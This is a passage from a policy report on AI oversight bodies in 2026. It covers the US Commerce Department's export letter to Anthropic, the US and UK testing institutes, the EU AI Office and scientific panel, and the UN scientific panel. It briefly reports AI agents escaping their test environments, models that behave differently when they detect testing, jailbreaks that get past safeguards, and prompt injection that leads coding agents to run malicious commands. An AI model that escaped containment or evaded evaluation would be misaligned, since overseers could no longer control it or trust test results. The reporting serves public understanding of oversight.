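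When the task force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force can't guarantee them legal protection, because a federal agency can promise not to take action itself but can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does protect companies that monitor their networks and share information about threats, but it was due to expire in December unless Congress renewed it.

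### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department now has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, whose members can take people to court. An attorney general's memo dated 13 October created it, but the department didn't announce it until 5 November. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* names Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, and Stephen Weiss as co-chairs. The other members come from the FBI and from divisions that handle crime, competition, fraud and national security. The group will organise the department's AI cases, recommend priorities and represent the department in dealings with the White House task force.

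Its main targets seem to be people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies and fraudsters. AI developers appear in the plans largely as companies whose technology the government wants to protect. The group is also taking over the work of a task force that Attorney General Pam Bondi announced in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same lawyers may therefore be prosecuting AI fraud and trying to overturn state laws meant to make AI safer.

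Under the memo, prosecutors should tell the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review says the memo doesn't appear to require separate approval, but that extra notification tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another office to lobby. The attorney general could already overrule any federal prosecutor, but his staff may now hear about a case, and have a chance to discourage it, earlier than before.

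The group will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' efforts to obey the law. This guidance may affect developers more than a few prosecutions would. Federal prosecutors consider a company's internal controls when they decide whether to charge it, so corporate lawyers study such guidance and advise their clients to follow it. If the guidance favoured outside testing of models, some companies would probably adopt it as a precaution.

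### The letter to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. In the opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he said that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that led it to shut down its two most capable models.

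Lutnick had signed the letter, which required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Bloomberg reporters saw a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it.

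The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, because under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone. This had much the same effect as a formal ban, which the government had not imposed.

The government's reasons for acting are less clear. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that rival models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. Anthropic had an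 interest in playing down the problem, and the government didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos on 26 June. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm, among other commitments. The department obtained these commitments although no law required them.

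### A strong power on uncertain legal ground

Export law was an odd tool for this job. Congress and the Commerce Department designed it mainly to control who receives particular goods, software and technical information. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several weak points:

- The department treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of software generally wasn't one.
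- Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but required licences for foreigners from every country.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already.

The last point is weaker than the others, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department made it less likely that a court would settle the question by lifting the controls so soon.

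A company in Anthropic's position might prefer to negotiate even if it expected to win in court, because it can't easily wait for a ruling. The letter took effect immediately, and disobeying it could have meant criminal charges. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion.

Other developers could draw the same conclusion. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, another company announced that the government had asked it to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, and that it would do so. Mayer Brown's lawyers don't name the company or claim that the letter to Anthropic was the reason. But a voluntary request from the government must be harder to refuse two weeks after a competitor has lost its main product. The September accord may have been harder to refuse for the same reason,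 although Anthropic had other reasons to sign. Even while protesting against the letter, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Hoefer's main worry is that one-off decisions like this gradually turn into a rule that nobody has debated. Normally, a regulator publishes a draft rule, and companies and the public can object. Here the government acted by private letter, and everyone else had to guess what would trigger the next one. Hoefer concedes that events may move too fast for ordinary rulemaking, but a company that wants to avoid a second letter still has no published standard to meet.

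### The centre that tests the models

The Commerce Department's testing centre has changed its name twice in three years. The Biden administration launched it in November 2023, without a law establishing it, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its staff access to major new models before and after release.

Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the cases they tried. They published the results in November, about a month after Anthropic released the model.

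In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Its staff kept testing models for dangerous abilities and paid more attention to foreign ones. That September they reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek had published its models for anyone to download, so the centre didn't need the company's permission to test them. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

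That month, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department and says the arrangement has raised concerns about its independence. The White House responded with a statement confirming PCAST's risk study.

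The centre never had a court's independence. Its staff work for a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and no statute protects their findings from him. Custom was the main protection. NIST has a long reputation for careful measurement, and its scientists normally decide for themselves what their results mean.

There is a reasonable case for involving the White House more closely. If testers discover that a model can break into power grids, the president's staff should hear about it quickly, and a report that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department could arrive too late. But the arrangement has no written terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House only gets finished results or can also ask testers to drop a subject, delay a report or look harder at a company the president dislikes. People who read the centre's verdict on DeepSeek, for example, need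 to believe that it would have published an equally damaging result about an American company.

Developers let the centre see unreleased models on the understanding that it will help them find problems. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, and the export letter arrived within days of the launch. Nothing public shows that the centre's results led to the letter. But companies may share less if they suspect that test results go straight to officials who can take a product off the market.

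Intelligence agencies have been seeking a bigger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. These agencies have experts and secret information about foreign hackers that a standards agency lacks. They also publish much less, so outside researchers would have fewer results to check.

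### The British institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no more legal power than the American centre. It also isn't independent of ministers, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers said in 2024 that they would put it on a statutory footing, but Parliament hasn't passed a law to do so. Like the American centre, it originally had "Safety" in its name, and the government changed the word to "Security" in February 2025.

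The British institute has had a lot more money than the American one. It grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The British institute has been able to hire researchers from leading AI companies and to publish some of its testing software for others to use.

It also publishes broad findings about the models it tests, sometimes without naming them. In a December 2025 report on trends, its researchers wrote that they had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. They also noted progress, since they needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting dangerous biological information from one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Leaving out the names makes companies more willing to cooperate, but customers can't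 use the results to choose the safer model.

The institute also funds outside research. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, supports work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. By early 2026 it had about £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Academics can therefore get money from the programme to study problems that companies neglect. Some of that money comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. Their contributions are tiny for companies of their size and give them no say over test results, but the institute already has reason to stay on good terms with them because it can't compel them to provide access to their models.

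## The European Union's expert groups and AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and order a model off the European market. It can therefore examine models without relying on companies' goodwill. The Commission's AI Office does this work, and a panel of 60 scientists can formally warn the office about a particular model. The Commission's first expert group on AI had a looser task, and some of its members complained publicly that industry had weakened its advice.

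### The High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them for ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. Judging by their affiliations, a little under half the members came from companies and business associations, including Google, SAP, Airbus and Bosch. About a third came from universities and research institutes, and around seven represented consumers, workers, disabled people or digital rights campaigners. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who later convened AAAI's 2025 panel, was a member.

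The group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines, which were voluntary, set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

The second main report, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, came out in June 2019. Its 33 recommendations covered research funding, skills, data and the need for new laws. Before the group finished its work in July 2020, it turned the seven requirements into a checklist that companies could use on their own systems.

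### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had helped write the guidelines, attacked them in the week they appeared. He writes in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that he and Urs Bergmann of the online fashion retailer Zalando had spent months drafting "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

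Ala-Pietilä then gently asked Metzinger whether the words "non-negotiable" could be removed. Later, many members from industry, and others who wanted a more positive document, insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. The final text uses the term "critical concerns" for some of the same subjects. Metzinger also complained that only four of the 52 members were ethicists.

He had made the same complaint three weeks earlier in slides for an event at the European Parliament, calling the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and saying they no longer had any non-negotiable red lines (Metzinger, 2019). Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported his account. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, she named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, as the person who had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl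 declined to comment. Most of what outsiders know about the argument therefore comes from members who lost it, though the published text confirms the result they described.

There was a reasonable case for softer wording. Voluntary guidelines can't forbid anything, and the group could ask for bans in its second report, which did recommend banning the mass scoring of individuals with AI. The guidelines also carry a notice that the members supported the overall framework but didn't necessarily agree with every sentence. Still, members could use an ethics document to tell legislators what they thought the law should prohibit, and companies that such a law might restrict had an obvious reason to prefer the word "concerns". The dispute wasn't simply between industry and ethicists, however, since Bergmann worked for a company and had drafted the red lines with Metzinger.

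The group also said little about long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch reports, with slight exaggeration, that a section in which Metzinger and others warned about extremely intelligent systems disappeared completely. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, confirms that the group left out passages that he and Metzinger worked on. The final guidelines did keep a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of longer-term concerns, with a footnote explaining that many people considered these concerns unrealistic.

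Despite his anger, Metzinger called the result "the best in the world on the subject" and thought the United States and China had nothing comparable.

### Which ideas reached the AI Act

After receiving the group's advice, the Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 that proposed rules for high-risk uses of AI but no outright bans. Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission included several bans in the AI Act it proposed in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted a much-amended version in 2024.

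| Subject of the group's advice | What the AI Act does about it |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, whether a government or a company does it |
| AI that people mistake for a person | Requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| Identifying and tracking people | Lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes and, except in emergencies, with permission |
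| Human oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency | Turns them into legal duties for high-risk systems |
| Autonomous weapons | Leaves them out, because the act doesn't cover military uses |
| AI that people can't control | Lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess |

The act's preamble names the expert group and lists its seven requirements as principles, so the group clearly influenced the duties for high-risk systems. It is harder to show that the group caused the ban on social scoring, because many politicians already wanted to rule out anything like China's social credit schemes. But the ban is stronger than what Metzinger had asked for in the guidelines. A company that breaks one of the act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

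The group probably had little influence on the rule on loss of control. Neither the White Paper nor the 2021 proposal dealt with it in this form, and legislators worked out most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, most of the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines.

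### A scientific panel without companies

On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed two bodies under the AI Act, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum of interested parties. The panel has 60 members, none of whom may work for a company that provides AI. The forum includes companies, academics and campaigners, and has 174 members according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

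Article 68 of the act requires panel members to have up-to-date expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds rules on appointments and conflicts of interest. The Commission must advertise the seats, can appoint no more than 60 people, and gives them renewable two-year terms. During that term, a member can't be an employee of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission has to publish these declarations, whereas members of the US panels described earlier generally filed theirs in confidence.

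The test covers current employment and contracts but not past ones, so Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, could join. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before their release, but the regulation covers the expert's own relationship with a provider and doesn't mention contracts that the expert's employer may have. Excluding everyone with such connections would have kept some of the people who know frontier models best off the panel.

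Some observers worried more about the national quotas. At least four fifths of the panel's members must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should have one to three members if qualified people apply. In October 2025, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, asked in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* how likely it was that every small country had an expert on advanced AI. Zenner thought earlier European groups had relied too much on generalists, and wanted people who had tested models independently.

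The European Commission's list of panel members includes Hobbhahn, the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. It also has at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries, plus Norway and Iceland. These quotas may have kept out a few stronger candidates, but the representation they guarantee gives the panel some legitimacy in countries that build no frontier models but are affected by the decisions.

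The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, as chair. His deputy, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. In November 2026 that organisation and others urged EU leaders to enforce the act fully, including with fines and the removal of models from the market, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The independence test covers ties to AI providers, so a member's connection with a group that wants strict enforcement counts only if it must be declared as an interest. Another member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Verdict reports, and might have to vote on a warning to officials he advises.

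### From an alert to an order

The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert under Article 90. Members can send one if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for stricter rules as a model with "systemic risk". An alert can lead to an order in six steps:

1. Some members prepare the alert. They don't need the AI Office's permission, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the office has requested, so they would apparently have to do the work unpaid.
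2. The panel votes, and more than half of all members must agree. With 60 members, that means 31. The alert must give a contact point for the model's provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else it considers relevant.
3. The AI Office evaluates the alert and has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks don't start until it has a complete alert.
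4. If the office goes ahead, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand documents from the company. It can also have experts test the model, with access to its source code if necessary.
5. The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
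6. A company that refuses can be fined, and it can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The panel decides nothing after the vote in the second step. If the office takes up an alert, officials pick three panel members to advise on the measures, but the Commission doesn't have to follow their advice. If the office does nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information.

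The other weak point is that the panel has no right to inspect a company's records. A member whom officials have put in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents if at least a third of the panel supports the request. The office may refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task can see the documents, so the other members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the best evidence for it.

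The Commission hadn't mentioned any qualified alert by 25 November 2026, when it published an account of the panel's latest meeting. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation's publication requirement covers the panel's opinions, with exceptions for secrets, but doesn't expressly mention alerts.

The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting about AI models that had escaped human control, where the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke. Members then contributed questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This was quicker than preparing an alert and needed no majority vote, but it worked only because the office already wanted to question the companies.

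### The AI Office's powers and first cases

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so its orders and fines are formally Commission decisions. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year.

The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a demand for documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year.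 He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

So far the office has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

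The office also looked into the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November, the office sent both companies more questions. They had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, and say whether anyone in the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

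A few days later, Virkkunen confirmed to journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report can't do much about incidents that a company hasn't noticed.

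Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Nobody had been fined, and a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

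The US Commerce Department moved much faster in June with its export letter to Anthropic. The Commission has to name the legal basis for a request, set a deadline and warn about possible fines, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. These steps protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but they could be too slow if a dangerous model were already loose.

Staffing may be a problem too. The AI Office has around 125 employees, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, and they deal with much more than frontier models. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act for the European Parliament, called for the office to have more technical staff, more money, and independence in how it works. The newspaper also reports that the EU could not test Anthropic's Mythos until months after the US export order. The US government can apparently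 delay the office's tests of American models, even if European law entitles the office to run them.

American pressure could also affect the office's decisions. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The commissioners who would approve a fine for OpenAI must also consider trade with the United States.

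### Does the act cover research and testing?

Legislators didn't want the act to regulate science, so they wrote two exclusions into Article 2. One covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. If a university group trains a model only to study how neural networks store facts, the act doesn't apply to that model, however large it is. The exclusion would end if members of the group founded a company and sold access to the model.

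The other exclusion, which matters more to companies, covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament similarly warn that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research and testing. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

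Both sides can cite the act. An agent that attacks another company's computers is acting in the real world, but the act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these agents to get out. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible case as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

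That argument is strongest for a model the company also sells in Europe. The exclusion covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so it wouldn't protect tests on a model that European customers were already using. For an unreleased model, the Commission would probably have to argue that its later release made the company answerable for how it was developed. No court has ruled on this, and companies don't yet know how carefully European law requires them to contain an experiment.

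### Duties that begin during training

Some duties depend on how much computation was used to train a model. In guidelines published in 2025, the AI Office treats a model that can generate text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*). The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

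A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion such values and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Two trillion more tokens would take it over.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. If the developer has reserved enough chips for 5 × 10^25 operations, the model will cross the threshold a fifth of the way through training, but the developer would have to notify the Commission much earlier because it knows the plan before training starts. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can reject the argument.

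Early notice of a model lets the AI Office prepare questions and tests while the developer can still change it, whereas an advisory panel usually hears about a model when everyone else does. The notice requirement doesn't oblige developers to get permission before training. The amount of computation used is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The act therefore lets the Commission designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Alerts about smaller models may turn out to be the panel's most useful, because its scientists might notice a dangerous model that a computation threshold would miss.

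Neither the threshold nor an alert would do much about a model that a company never releases. According to the act's preamble, the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company might use such a model to do its AI research, and it is debatable whether that research is essential to its products. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because its reporting duties extend to internal use.

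## The United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report

The EU's scientific panel can warn a regulator about a particular model. The United Nations has no AI regulator, so its panel of 40 experts can only tell governments what researchers know. Another international group has been doing similar work since late 2023 for the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel.

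### From an advisory body to a resolution

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments needed a firmer factual basis. In their final report in September 2024, they proposed an international scientific panel. A few days later world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that included a promise to create such a panel.

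Diplomats took another 11 months to agree on what the panel would be. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the arguments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the science. Negotiators widely agreed that big technology companies should not steer the panel. Governments also wanted to limit the role of UN agencies, which compete with each other for mandates and donations. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they settled for a vague text.

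The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Each year the panel must write a summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can add shorter "thematic briefs". Members analyse existing research and don't run their own experiments. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly meeting of governments, companies and others.

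The panel can't study military AI. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) excluded military uses from the resolution itself. By July, negotiators had extended the exclusion to all of the panel's work. Members have taken this to exclude autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

The Assembly gave the panel no new money. UN staff support it from existing budgets, and donors must disclose their contributions. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel during the session that opens in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

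### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

Under the resolution, the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites research in which attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read, and tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. That finding is policy-relevant, and if other studies showed that asking a person to confirm each command prevents most of these attacks, the panel could report that too. It would be prescriptive to write that governments should forbid hospitals to use agents without such a check. Research can estimate how many attacks the check would stop, but it can't settle how much delay a hospital should accept in return.

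In a few places the members came close to recommending policy or did so. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change required in governance was a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems behind it. They were more careful when they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, though a UN panel could be expected to favor a UN platform.

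McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that many of the panel's questions are themselves political, such as how countries should attract investment in AI. The report warns that a few companies hold too much power over AI, but it also favours spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which would probably mean relying on those same companies. This is a fair criticism of the members' assumptions. But any panel has to choose its questions, and that choice isn't neutral even when the panel is barred from prescribing policy.

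### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

Guterres issued an open call in October 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. More than 2,600 people became candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them (New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*). On 4 February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 seats. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole, so his office and the three UN bodies had made the real selection.

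The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same employer, and no UN employees. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The nationality limit is based on members' citizenship, not where they work. Menna El-Assady, an Egyptian, teaches in Zurich, while Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal work at Princeton University. American institutions therefore employ more panel members than there are Americans on the panel.

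Unlike the EU's independence rule, the panel's limit on employers doesn't exclude AI companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and doubts that governments can protect the panel from the industry's influence.

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep this information up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish it. This matters when somebody questions a member's independence, as Ukraine's delegate did on the day of the vote. He said that, on the information available, the expert Russia had nominated had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. A published declaration would have let other delegations check how serious the conflict was.

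### The vote and the American objection

The Assembly would probably have appointed the members without a vote if the United States hadn't asked for one. On 12 February, 117 countries voted in favour, including Russia, China and many American allies. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states didn't vote.

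The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

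Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries and China, replied that these countries needed a fair say in how the world governs AI. Spain's delegate argued that no state could build the necessary rules alone. The British delegate supported the panel but said its members would have to earn trust, and urged them to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.

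Lovelace's objection doesn't fit the panel's powers. Lennon and Mohamed (2026) explain in *Putting humans at the centre* that the panel can't set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The United States had also let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. But American officials had some reason to see the panel as a first step towards international rules. Under the same resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI, and the panel's reports are supposed to inform those talks. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel anyway, because members serve in a personal capacity.

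### A report in four months

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, they published their preliminary report on 1 July.

The panel's members divided the subject into seven areas, from AI science to child safety, and summarised published research on each. Staff from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content, but their work went beyond that kind of help. The members postponed wider consultation with outside experts. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy,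 who coordinates the secretariat, said that the report's findings on inequality were "independently verified" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026)). That overstates the members' work, because they collected other people's results without repeating the tests.

The schedule probably left too little time for review to catch some small mistakes. In one place the members wrote that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that hadn't existed in 1940, but in the summary the year is 1945. They also wrote that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, although an earlier passage makes a similar claim only about deepfake pornography. These errors don't affect the main conclusions.

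### What the members found

The members found rapid progress on tests designed to be hard. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science at doctoral level, the best models' score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The members also cited a study in which the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

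They gave several reasons not to take such scores at face value. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share.

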